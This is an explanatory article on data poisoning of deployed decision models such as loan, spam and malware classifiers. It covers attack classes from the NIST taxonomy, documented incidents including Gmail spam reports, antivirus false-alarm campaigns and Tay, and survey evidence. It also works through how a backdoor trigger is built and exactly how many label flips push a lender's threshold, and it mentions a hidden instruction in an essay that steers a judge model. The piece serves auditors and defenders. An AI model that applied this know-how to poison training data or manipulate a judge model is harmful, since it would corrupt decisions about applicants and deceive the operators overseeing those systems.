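# Data poisoning of deployed AI decision models: how it shifts decision criteria and how to detect it

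## What a decision model learns from data, and why its code does not show it

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds, alters or removes a machine-learning model's training records so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not need to change the program code. Decision models, which are trained models whose output decides or strongly influences what happens to a case, are an obvious target. Banks use them on loan applications and card payments, mail providers on incoming messages, employers on job applications, and examiners on written answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam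 filters followed in 2008. Most of the terms used below come from the taxonomy's March 2025 edition.

### From a case to a score, and from a score to a decision

A decision model first turns a case into a number, the score, and then compares the score with a threshold. A simple loan model takes the fields of an application (income, existing debt, type of employment), multiplies each by a weight, adds the results to a constant and squeezes the sum into a probability of default:

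p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Here the x's are the fields, and the model's parameters are the weights (the w's) and the constant b. A neural network has far more parameters and a longer formula, but the formula and parameters play the same roles. Parameters and threshold together fix the decision criterion, the rule that the model in effect applies to a kind of case. The model can run without a written version of this rule, and usually nobody writes one.

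Training sets the parameters. Each training record holds a past case and its label, the answer attached to it, such as "repaid" or "defaulted". The fitting program computes p for every record, uses a loss function to measure how far the predictions are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters until the loss stops falling. The usual loss for a yes-or-no outcome is −ln p for a borrower who defaulted and −ln(1 − p) for one who repaid. Suppose n records have the same values for every input the model uses, and k of them are labeled "defaulted". Their total loss is −k ln p − (n − k) ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = k/n. The predicted risk for such a group is therefore the share of its records labeled "defaulted".

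A fictional lender trains a model on 100,000 loan records, of which 5,000 ended in default. The newly self-employed account for 1,000 of these records and 200 of the defaults. The other 99,000 records have 4,800 defaults, or about 4.8%. The lender refuses any application with a predicted default risk of 10% or more. If the model has a field that marks the newly self-employed and does not distinguish between them in other ways, it predicts a risk of 200/1,000 = 20% for each of them. The lender receives 10,000 applications a month, 100 of them from this group, and refuses all 100. (A real model's predictions would vary with income and debt, and some would fall below the threshold.) No employee wrote a rule about the newly self-employed. If fewer than 100 of the group's 1,000 records had been labeled as defaults, the same training program would have produced a model that accepts them.

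### What a code review can find

The lender's code consists of one program that fits the model and another that scores applications with the fitted parameters. A reviewer who reads both will find the formula, the loss function and the comparison with 10%, but not the 20%. If someone changes the labels and the lender refits the model, the code's version history gains no entry, and each program's checksum (a short value computed from a file, which changes when the file does) stays the same.

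*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, states that a model takes its decision logic from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. Vassilev and colleagues list control of the training data and control of the source code as separate attacker capabilities. Evidence that no attacker controlled the source code therefore does not show whether one controlled the training data.

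Checksums of other files help more, within limits. The parameter file's checksum changes at every retraining, legitimate or not, so a change does not indicate tampering. A match proves only that the file in use is the one the training run produced. The NSA also recommends checksums for datasets, to reveal alterations during storage or transmission. They do this well, but they cannot reveal that a record was already false when it arrived.

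In a model with twenty weights, an auditor can read the parameters directly and may notice that the weight on self-employment has moved, but it is harder to tell what moved it. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) describe in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* how learned models entangle their inputs, so that a shift in the values of one field can change the weights of all the others, whether the owner refits the model in one batch or lets it adapt continuously. They call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Weights therefore also move every time a model is retrained on unpoisoned data.

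### The retraining cycle and the people who can reach the data

Models become outdated as the cases they handle, or how those cases relate to outcomes, change over time. For example, interest rates rise, new kinds of work appear, or the lender starts advertising in another region. Such change is called drift if nobody intends to manipulate the model. The usual response is retraining, which means fitting the model again, wholly or in part, on newer data. The lender collects cases, labels them, fits the model, tests it and releases it, then repeats the process.

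More people have access to the data at collection than at any other stage. Applicants fill in their own forms, brokers fill in others, and a credit bureau or data vendor supplies further fields. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists open datasets, web scraping and third-party vendors as the usual sources of poisoned data. Organisations accept this exposure because many cannot afford to gather and label their own data, as *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) points out. The NSA warns that third-party data may be wrong by accident or by malice, and that the damage carries over from a model trained on it to any further model built on that one. Employees and intruders can also alter records in storage, so the NSA asks the buyer to guard them from the moment of ingestion.

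Labels and cases often come from different people. A loan's label comes from payment records months later, and someone has to decide whether a restructured loan counts as a default. A servicing firm that reports those outcomes controls labels without handling applications. Mail providers can take labels from users who press "spam" or "not spam". In malware detection, an attacker may control the record but not the label. Vassilev and colleagues describe platforms to which attackers can submit files, while antivirus signatures supply the labels. An attacker there has to use clean-label poisoning, in which a manipulated record keeps a label that looks right. Lenders also lack labels for the applicants they refused, who leave no repayment history with them.

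When analysts fit a model, they drop records, fill in missing values and give some records extra weight, and each of these choices changes what the program fits. A lender may also hand the whole job to a contractor. Cinà and colleagues treat this as a separate setting, because the contractor can train on data that the customer never sees. The customer can still check accuracy on its own records, so a dishonest contractor will keep the accuracy high.

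Testing can miss poisoned data because teams commonly set aside part of the collected data, say a fifth, and test the new model on it. If false labels entered at collection, about a fifth of them end up in the test set, where they count as correct answers. A model that has learned the false pattern will score better on those records than one that has not. NSA calls for fresh verification and validation whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, and wants that material handled as securely as the original training data. A test set drawn from the same suspect data formally meets the call for fresh testing but does little to serve its purpose.

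After release, a model's decisions help determine which records exist next time. When those decisions, or users' reactions to them, become later training data, they create a feedback loop that attackers can exploit. In the real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list, including the campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, attackers sent their samples after a first release and counted on the next update. Vassilev and colleagues also describe research on detectors that guard industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its signals drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while operators collect this data can get the detector to accept them as normal, so that a later real attack goes undetected.

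### Poisoning and its look-alikes

Drift and poisoning can move a criterion in the same direction. If a recession raises defaults among the newly self-employed from 20% to 30%, the labels are accurate and a model that predicts a higher risk is correct. The NSA's table of the AI life cycle lists maliciously modified data at every stage from collection onwards, but drift only at the last two, when the model is in use.

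Honest labelling errors are harder to distinguish from poisoning, because the labels are false in both cases. A faulty import that marks defaulted loans as repaid lowers the predicted risk exactly as label flipping would, which is poisoning that changes only the labels. Given the same records, the fitting program produces the same parameters whatever anyone's motive was. Proof of intent has to come from other evidence, such as access logs, the supplier's history and who gained by the change. The effect on applicants is the same either way, and the lender has to repair the model in both cases, but intent bears on whether the source will supply false labels again.

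In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that a finished model gets wrong, without changing the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US state agencies used to check identities. In the second half of 2020, it found more than 80,000 attempts by people seeking unemployment benefits to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or other people's pictures. Evasion need not be sophisticated. Researchers identified 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring.

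An applicant who overstates her income to get one loan also exploits the criterion without changing it. Her false income may still end up in next year's training data. It would then be bad data, but it would be poisoning only if she had meant to influence the model.

Prompt injection affects language models, which receive their instructions and the material to be judged as one stretch of text. An essay may contain a hidden instruction to give it full marks, and a judge model (a language model that scores, ranks or approves the work of people or of other models) may follow it. Removing the instruction returns the marks to normal because the model's parameters never changed. Poisoning puts the fault in the model itself, so cleaning up one essay does not fix it, and the fault applies to the next essay too.

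### What attackers want

NIST assigns an identifier to each class of attack, which lets auditors and suppliers refer to the same class. The table lists the identifiers relevant to a decision model.

| Class in the NIST taxonomy | Identifier | What the attacker controls | Effect on a decision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | NISTAML.013 | Part of the training data | Decisions get worse across the board |
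| Targeted poisoning | NISTAML.024 | Part of the training data | Decisions change for chosen cases |
| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 | Part of the training data, and the later case | Decisions change when a case carries the trigger |
| Clean-label poisoning | NISTAML.012 | Training records, but not their labels | General or chosen damage |
| Model poisoning | NISTAML.011, .026 | The parameters themselves | General or chosen damage, without false records |
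| Evasion | NISTAML.022 | The later case only | One wrong decision; the model stays as it was |
| Prompt injection | NISTAML.018, .015 | Text that a language model reads | Wrong output while the text is present |

Anyone copying identifiers into an audit form should check for corrections, because in June 2025 NIST reported an error in one of the index pages where Vassilev and colleagues list them.

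The oldest aim of data poisoning is to damage a model's performance in general. Cinà and colleagues call this indiscriminate poisoning, and Zhao and colleagues call it untargeted. NIST calls it an attack on availability, because a model that is wrong often enough is unusable. In the 2008 work on spam filters, the researchers designed spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter came to associate those words with spam and blocked good messages. Such attacks may need a large share of the training data if the attacker only flips labels. According to Vassilev and colleagues, they also tend to be easy to notice, since ordinary measures such as accuracy fall sharply.

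An attacker may want to change the decisions only for a single applicant, or for a subpopulation that shares a few features, and leave the rest of the model's behaviour alone. The lender's newly self-employed applicants are one such subpopulation. They make up 1% of its applications, so even if the model decided all 100 of them wrongly every month, the overall error rate would rise by at most one percentage point, which a manager could easily attribute to chance. Subpopulation attacks require little knowledge of the model and need fewer poisoned records for smaller groups. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite an impossibility result for subpopulation attacks.

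A backdoor is a learned exception that applies only when a case carries a particular mark, called the trigger. The first published example, BadNets (2017), added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of the attacker's choice. The trained model then put any image with the patch into that class. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later case, since someone has to supply the trigger. For the lender, the trigger would be some unusual but harmless-looking entry on the application form. Hardly any honest application contains it, so the model passes a test on ordinary applications. Vassilev and colleagues also report a finding that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors in the data are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features.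 For example, if every past borrower from one small employer had repaid, the lender's model could learn a correct exception of the same form.

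## Known cases, and how strong the evidence is

A fully documented case of data poisoning would show that someone deliberately corrupted training data, that the operator trained a model on it, and that the model's decisions changed as a result. Public reports often establish that someone submitted false data, but rarely that the operator retrained a model on it. Most of these reports come from spam filtering and malware detection, where operators expect attackers and watch for them.

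### Gmail's spam filter

Gmail's spam filter combines a sender-reputation system, a large linear classifier, a neural network and some components that Google keeps secret. Attackers can influence its training data by reporting spam as "not spam". Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly do this on a huge scale. He counted at least four large malicious attempts to skew the classifier this way between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

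He does not say how far they succeeded, including whether Google ever released a version trained on the false reports or whether more spam reached inboxes. He also does not explain how Google told attackers from users who had pressed the wrong button. Outsiders would need Google's logs to find out. The post is still good evidence that the attempts took place, because it comes from the company that observed them. It also recommends countermeasures, such as limiting how many training examples one user can supply. Other publications cite the case but do not confirm it independently. For example, researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky retell it as a precedent in Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, and they too describe it only as something spammers tried.

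Bursztein also counts the use of feedback systems against legitimate content as data poisoning. In 2017, a group from the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores to push down its ranking. However, such ratings lower an app's average even if no model is trained on them. The attack would have poisoned a decision model only if a store had fitted a ranking model to the ratings, and Bursztein does not describe how the stores ranked apps.

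### False labels for malware

Antivirus companies license each other's detection engines, swap malware samples and send suspicious files to VirusTotal, a Google service that shares them with the industry. A false file or verdict can therefore spread from one company to many others.

AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, summarises an investigation by McAfee's threat researchers, who had noticed an unusual rise in reports of a particular ransomware family. Someone had submitted many samples of the family to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. All of the samples had the same compile time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar, because the submitter had put one original file through a tool that rewrites program code. Some of the resulting files could not run, yet they still received the family's label.

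AVID classifies the case as poisoning during data preparation. The entry doesn't identify any model trained on the samples, any decision that changed or any motive. If a company did train on them, its detector would have learned from many near-copies of one file, all labeled as ransomware even though some were harmless. This could plausibly distort a model, but that is an inference from the samples, and nobody at McAfee has reported observing it.

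The effects are easier to see in a series of false alarms from 2012 and 2013. In November 2012, Kaspersky's antivirus program wrongly classified files from the internet companies Tencent and Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam as malicious. Kaspersky (2015) attributed the errors to an unknown source that had uploaded bad files to VirusTotal. It added that the leading antivirus makers met privately at a Berlin conference in October 2013 to compare incidents and discuss the motive, and that nobody had identified the attacker. Kaspersky published this statement while defending itself against an accusation, so it had an interest in presenting itself as a victim.

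However, executives at other companies described similar attacks in interviews that Reuters published in August 2015. Dennis Batchelder, Microsoft's director of antimalware research, recalled that in March 2013 many customers complained that Microsoft's antivirus program had quarantined printer code. After about six hours, he found that someone had inserted malicious code into a legitimate file. Microsoft had classified the altered file as malicious, and its program then quarantined the genuine printer code because the two looked so similar. Over the following months, his team found hundreds and eventually thousands of good files altered to look malicious. Employees at Avast found doctored network drivers in several language versions. AVG's former chief technology officer described waves of bad samples that came usually four times a year for about four years, until early 2013.

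These are the best-documented cases of false data changing an automated decision. Competing companies reported the same kind of file, and in Microsoft's case the wrong decision showed up on customers' computers. The size of the damage is unknown. Security executives told Reuters that antivirus software raises false alarms for many reasons and that companies often catch an incident after it has reached only a few customers.

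### The accusation against Kaspersky

Who altered the files is in dispute. Two anonymous former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that the company had secretly caused rivals' products to raise false alarms for more than ten years, most actively between 2009 and 2013. They said co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies he believed were copying his technology. According to them, the company's staff studied how competitors' products detected malware, planted malicious code in common software and sent the result to VirusTotal anonymously.

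Kaspersky called the accusations "meritless and simply false". The two sources declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to Microsoft's printer incident. Avast's chief operating officer suspected well-equipped malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense. Batchelder had told his staff not to look for a culprit. There is good evidence that files were altered, but the case against Kaspersky rests on two sources whom only Reuters can question.

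Kaspersky does acknowledge an open experiment in 2010. It told VirusTotal that it regarded some harmless files as malicious, and within a week and a half as many as 14 other companies declared them dangerous too. The accounts differ on details. Reuters reported ten files and Kaspersky twenty, while KrebsOnSecurity (2015), security journalist Brian Krebs's site, reported that a German computer magazine had created the files. All three say the purpose was to expose vendors that copied other companies' verdicts.

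Boris Sharov, the chief executive of Kaspersky's Russian competitor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity that his company had run a similar test. Dr.Web slightly modified some clean files, sent them to a testing laboratory, and told the laboratory they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway. A week later, half of all the products did, although Dr.Web had never marked the files as malicious. Sharov doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked its rivals. He had no obvious reason to protect a competitor, but he had an interest in defending this kind of test because his own company had run one.

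None of these incidents necessarily involved a learned model. A company can copy another vendor's verdict into a list of known malware and block every file that resembles an entry, without training a model. Sharov's explanation, that some vendors follow others and do not analyse files themselves, fits this kind of automated labelling. So does Batchelder's explanation that a clean file resembled one Microsoft had already labelled malicious. An operator can correct a list by deleting the wrong entry, but a model trained on the wrong verdict has to be retrained to remove its effect. Antivirus verdicts also serve as training labels, so the same false alarms could have poisoned a learned detector, but no one in these accounts traced them to one.

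### Tay and falsified police records

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. It learned from its conversations while in use, and Twitter users got it to post racist messages. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) describes the users as having poisoned it. The change in behaviour is beyond doubt because it happened in public.

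The messages do not show how much of this behaviour Tay had learned, though. A chatbot can also repeat or continue offensive text from its current conversation, which would be closer to prompt injection. Checking whether Tay produced such messages in new conversations with people who had not provoked it would help distinguish the two. Tay also made no decisions about loans, jobs or mail. The case is a reason to screen public input before a system learns from it, but it is poor evidence of how easily an attacker could move a lender's decision criterion.

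Predictive policing systems forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. They are trained on police records, some of which are known to be false. If officers in one district record thefts as lost property, the system will underestimate theft there, just as it would if an outsider had flipped the labels. The people who create the records work for the organisation that uses the forecasts, so no one has to break in to alter the data.

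The falsified records show that deliberately false data can reach a decision model through ordinary work, but not that anyone falsified them in order to change a forecast. An officer who falsifies a report to justify a stop, or to improve the month's figures, acts deliberately but probably has human readers in mind. He would be poisoning the model if he invented incidents because he knew that the software would then send more patrols to his district. According to Mondaq's *Poisoned At The Source*, a legal guide to the AI supply chain in Nigeria, poisoning calls for a different investigation, legal analysis and remedy than poor data quality does.

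### An ATLAS case without a victim

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies. One case study, AML.CS0028, concerns an AI model that its operator runs in the cloud inside a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The attacker gets in through the registry, the server from which the operator fetches containers. Trend Micro, the security company that submitted the case, has described it both as a "real-world data poisoning attack" and as a scenario showing how a supply chain compromise "could" poison a model's development pipeline.

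The announcement of AML.CS0028 names no victim, date or damage. Trend Micro found more than 8,000 container registries exposed on the internet, 70% of which allowed outsiders to write to them, and identified 1,453 AI models in the exposed registries. Attackers therefore had an opening, but these figures are not evidence that anyone used it to change a model's decisions. An auditor should count the case as a demonstration built on a real weakness unless MITRE or Trend Micro identifies a victim. It may also not be data poisoning in the strict sense, because swapping a stored model for a malicious one would be model poisoning.

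A case can be listed in the ATLAS catalogue without having been an attack. Raff and colleagues examined eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS, and found that several were academic experiments or weaknesses that researchers had disclosed to the company concerned. They classified two of the eight as poisoning. In one, a face-recognition company had left its training data and code open to anyone through a badly configured web service. In the other, researchers printed a patterned patch that prevents face recognition when stuck on a hat. They report no tampering with training data in either case. Raff and colleagues also looked for poisoning by attackers with partial or minimal knowledge of the victim's model and found no examples, although they had already excluded Tay because its users did everything by hand.

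### Credit, hiring, benefits, medicine and fraud

None of the works discussed here documents a confirmed poisoning of a deployed credit, hiring, benefits, medical or fraud model. The ID.me case involved benefits claims, but it was evasion rather than poisoning. Regulators' files, court records and companies' internal reports may contain cases these works do not cover.

Recent press coverage of banks contains forecasts but no named cases of data poisoning. *Интеллекту тесно в банках* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports a forecast by the security company Cross Technologies that banks' AI systems would be a main or additional target in 5–7% of attacks on large lenders in 2026, mostly by prompt injection and data poisoning. Another company estimated that there were about 1,070 successful attacks on Russian financial firms in 2025, and the most successful methods were social engineering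 and malware. Mondaq describes two hypothetical examples, a fraud model trained on fraudulent transactions labeled "legitimate" and a loan model that rejects applicants from certain regions.

An earlier forecast gives reason to be cautious about predictions of attacks on machine learning. In 2020, the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve training-data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples (the inputs used in evasion). At the end of that period, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) recalled the prediction in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* and could find only a few recorded accounts of attacks of any kind on machine learning.

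Surveys can uncover incidents that never became public. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five of them described an attack on machine learning itself, and two of those five described poisoning. One wrote vaguely of systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". The other reported that a partner company's employees who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort, harming the models".

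That last reply comes closest to a complete case, since it includes deliberate false labels, a model and damage to the model. But it is a single anonymous sentence, and the participant did not identify the company, what its models decided or how anyone established the sabotage. The model could have been a fraud detector or something unrelated to decisions about people. A third participant described an accident that an investigator could mistake for poisoning. A badly configured filter had made one family of malware so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than its predecessor.

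Two cases among 139 people are too few to establish a rate. If the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of practitioners who had seen poisoning would be about 0.2% to 5%. But Grosse and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, direct messages and online communities, so the sample was not random. Fifteen of the 24 positive replies gave too little detail to classify or described data breaches that may have been unrelated to machine learning.

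### Rare, or rarely noticed

There are two main explanations for why so few cases are on record. One is that attackers have little use for poisoning because they can get what they want more easily. Apruzzese and colleagues make this economic argument about attacks on machine learning in general. Attackers compare costs with benefits, and simple methods often work, as with the cropped and blurred phishing pages. A spammer on Facebook has to get past four layers of defence, which look for automation, fake or stolen accounts, suspicious activity and finally forbidden content. Only some of these layers rely on machine learning, and a spammer who concentrates on fooling one model may still be stopped at another layer.

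The evidence from Apruzzese and colleagues bears on poisoning only indirectly. Their case studies are about evasion, and they searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports, only for "evasion" (two results) and "adversarial machine learning" (six results). They point out that a real attacker would poison a dataset only as a means to another end, such as getting spam past a filter. By that reasoning, poisoning should appear where it is the easiest way to reach the attacker's goal.

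Raff and colleagues go further and call poisoning unrealistic for most companies. They reason from the cost of a hardened model, one that attackers cannot easily subvert but that usually makes more ordinary mistakes. If every mistake costs the same and training costs are ignored, the hardened model pays for itself only while its loss of accuracy stays below

z = A × p

where A is the normal model's accuracy and p is the share of its predictions that come under attack. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks on 1% of predictions, the company can afford to lose 0.95 percentage points. For poisoning, they set p close to zero, and then no loss of accuracy is worth accepting.

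But p is the quantity in dispute, and Raff and colleagues chose its value by judgement, so the result is not separate evidence that poisoning is rare. The formula also suits poisoning less well than evasion, where each attack affects one prediction. For example, a lender that retrains once on false labels may wrongly refuse every applicant from a group until it retrains on clean data. Their other arguments do not depend on p. For example, they cite studies in which poisoning often failed, and they note that an operator can return to an older copy of the data, though this helps only if the operator has noticed something wrong.

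Limited access to data is a stronger reason to expect few attacks. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about who could access their data and models. It found that access to training data was often restricted, and concluded that academic research on poisoning assumes attackers can alter unrealistically large shares of it. It also found that the basic conditions for poisoning do occur in practice, and that some attacks need only a little data. Its results on what the public can access are preliminary, and it cautions that the real exposure may be larger.

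Insiders and contractors account for part of that difference. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, the most common reason for calling poisoning irrelevant, given 14 times, was that outsiders could not access the data. The saboteurs in the same survey had access because the company had given them the data to label.

The other explanation is that operators miss attacks or keep quiet about them. Microsoft researchers interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), and ten named poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, more than named any other. The researchers suggested that Tay's fame might explain the choice, and one financial technology company did mention Tay as its worry. The ranking therefore reflects concern about poisoning rather than how often it happens. Of the 25 organisations that gave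 a usable answer about defence, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and the security engineers mostly had no way to detect an attack on one. Most of these organisations worked in fields such as cybersecurity, health care, government and banking, where one would expect above-average vigilance.

Even a team that checks its models may see nothing unusual. When Kaspersky's researchers poisoned their own spam model as an experiment, the standard quality measures barely changed, as they reported in Securelist. An operator that discovers an attack can usually keep it private. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a proposal for classifying AI security incidents, reports that few incident databases cover AI security at all, and that most databases collect media articles instead of reports from the affected organisations. The paper predicted that this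 would change once reporting becomes mandatory, for example under the EU's AI Act. Until then, such databases can hold only what a company or a journalist chose to publish. The press did not cover the antivirus incidents in detail for more than two years, although several large companies had known about them.

Both explanations probably hold, for different attackers. An applicant who wants one loan can overstate her income more easily than she can corrupt the data for next year's model. A spammer can press "not spam" with almost no effort, and someone employed to label records can falsify them without further access. We would therefore expect poisoning mainly where people can easily supply labels, which fits the known attempts against Gmail and the sabotage reported by a survey participant. But Google and the antivirus companies also look for abuse far more actively than a typical lender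 or employer does, so the same pattern would appear if poisoning were equally common elsewhere and went unnoticed. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to audit the training data of a random sample of operators, including those that have never reported a problem.

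## How a small amount of bad data changes a decision

Training does not check whether a record is true. The fitting program looks for the parameters that give the smallest average loss over all the records it receives:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ)

Here θ is the full set of parameters (the weights and the constant b), zᵢ is record i with its label, ℓ(zᵢ, θ) is the loss on that record, and n is the number of records. Each record pulls the parameters in the direction that would reduce its loss fastest. At the minimum, these pulls cancel. If someone changes a record, the pulls no longer cancel at the old parameters, so the next training run settles on slightly different ones.

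### How hard one record pulls

The influence function estimates this movement without refitting the model. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, cite a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang for it. If record z becomes z′, for example because someone flips its label, then approximately

θ̂_new − θ̂ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇ℓ(z′, θ̂) − ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)]

The gradient ∇ℓ gives the slope of a record's loss as each parameter increases, so the bracketed term is the change in the record's pull on the parameters. H, the Hessian matrix, measures how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. If many records bear on a parameter, the loss curves sharply as that parameter changes, so one record hardly moves it. One record moves a parameter much further when only a few records bear on it. The effect of a false record therefore depends mainly on how many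 other records bear on the same parameter, and much less on the size of the whole dataset.

For example, the lender has 1,000 records of newly self-employed applicants, including 200 defaults. Suppose one parameter sets the predicted risk for the whole group. Flipping one label from "defaulted" to "repaid" lowers the weighted sum in the model's formula by about 1/(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.00625, which lowers the predicted risk by 0.1 percentage points, from 20% to 19.9%. This matches the new default rate in the records, 199/1,000.

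The approximation is less reliable for large changes. Multiplying the step of 0.00625 by 101 flips gives a predicted risk of 11.7%, but refitting the model gives 9.9%. With a limit of 10%, the two figures lead to opposite decisions. An auditor can use influence estimates to rank suspicious records, but should refit the model to measure the effect of a batch of them.

### A problem with two levels

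Researchers describe poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another:

choose a change P, within a budget, that maximises A(θ̂(P)),
where θ̂(P) = argmin over θ of the average loss on the data after change P

The inner problem is the operator's ordinary training run, which works as intended. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses which records to add, alter or remove, but cannot set the parameters. A measures what the attacker gains from the resulting model, such as the number of newly self-employed applicants it accepts. The budget limits how many records the attacker can change. In *Data poisoning in action*, the security company F-Secure's account of its own experiments, the inner problem minimises the error on the training data and the outer problem maximises the error on test cases the attacker chooses.

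The two levels make the problem hard to solve exactly, because the value of any change depends on the model that training would produce from it. Gupta and colleagues proved that finding the smallest number of label flips that let a linear model give one case the desired answer is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every instance. This gives an operator little protection, because an attacker can use any change that works and is within their limits, even if it isn't the smallest.

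### The lender's changed criterion

If the lender's model makes a separate estimate for the newly self-employed, someone can bring that estimate below the 10% limit by making any of the changes in this table.

| Change to the training data | Records affected | Share of the data | Group's predicted risk | Default rate in all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 20% | 5.00% |
| Flip "defaulted" to "repaid" | 101 | 0.10% | 9.9% | 4.90% |
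| Delete records of defaults | 112 | 0.11% | 9.9% | 4.89% |
| Add false "repaid" records | 1,001 | 0.99% | just under 10% | 4.95% |

With 100 flips, the predicted risk would be exactly 10%, and the lender would still refuse the whole group. One more flip would change all 100 of the lender's monthly decisions about the group from refusal to approval. Together, the 101 flips would lower the overall default rate by a tenth of a percentage point, which could easily pass for ordinary variation.

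To get a group of m records with default rate r accepted under a limit t, the attacker has to flip slightly more than m(r − t) labels or add slightly more than m(r − t)/t false "repaid" records. At a limit of 10%, the attacker therefore needs ten times as many added records as flipped labels. The difference almost disappears when the attacker wants a group refused. Raising the predicted risk of another group of 1,000 records, with 48 defaults, to 10% takes 52 flipped labels or 58 false "defaulted" records. A lender with a low limit is thus more exposed to fabricated records that get people refused than to those that get people accepted.

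Poisoning can even raise a model's overall accuracy. Suppose the lender tests both models on 10,000 correctly labelled cases with the same mix of applicants, and counts a refusal as a prediction of default. The original model refuses 100 newly self-employed people, 80 of whom would have repaid, and accepts 480 people from other groups who default. These 560 errors give it an accuracy of 94.4%. The poisoned model makes the same 480 errors but accepts the 100 newly self-employed people, of whom only 20 default, so its accuracy is 95.0%. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, but the lender set its limit at 10% because a default costs far more than a lost customer.

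### When groups share weights

A real regression usually combines a field for the group with weights for income, debt and other fields that apply to everyone. In a logistic regression with a constant, a field for the group and no penalty on large weights, the group's average predicted risk still equals its share of "defaulted" labels, so the 101 flips cut that average from 20% to 9.9%. But individual predictions vary around the average, and the model will still refuse some applicants with low incomes or high debts. Many fitting programs also penalise large weights, which pulls the group's predictions towards those for everyone else.

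If the model has no field for the group, so that the group shares a weight with other applicants, the attack needs more flips and affects more people, which makes its effects easier to notice. Suppose the model only has a field for whether an applicant has been in the current job for less than two years. This is true of 10,000 records, including those of the 1,000 newly self-employed, and 1,200 of the 10,000 ended in default, so the predicted risk for all of them is 12%. The same 101 flips reduce it to 11%, which changes nobody's decision. The attacker would need 201 flips, one more than the number of defaults among the newly self-employed, and the lender would then also accept the other applicants with short job tenure.

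Gupta and colleagues measured how many label flips it takes to change a single decision by a linear model. They assumed that the attacker can change only labels and knows that the model is linear, but not how the operator trains it. For every test case, their tool found a number of flips sufficient for some linear model to fit the changed labels and give the attacker's desired answer. This number averaged 3,548 of 11,200 training records (32%) on a public loan dataset, about 3% on census data used to predict income, and under 1% on handwritten digits. In one case, flipping two labels out of more than a thousand was enough to change a digit's classification from "0" to "4".

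Lenders can't rely on the 32% as a safety margin. The definition requires the new model to fit every changed label perfectly, so the count includes records that a linear model would have got wrong without any attack, and loan data contain many of these. The low counts can also mislead, because changing that many labels doesn't always produce the desired decision. When Gupta and colleagues made the flips and retrained, they got the desired decision for 93% of the loan cases, but for only 33% of the census cases and 17% of the digits.

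### General damage

Random label flips are the simplest way to cause general damage, and their effect depends on the threshold. Flipping a share q of all labels at random changes a group's labelled rate from its true rate p to p + q(1 − 2p). At a threshold of 50%, this never moves a group to the other side as long as q is below one half. Random flips can push a group past the lender's 10% limit much more easily, because most of the lender's labels are "repaid" and so most flips create false defaults. Flipping 6% of the labels would raise the predicted risk of its ordinary applicants from 4.8% to 10.3%, and the lender would refuse everyone and notice the problem immediately.

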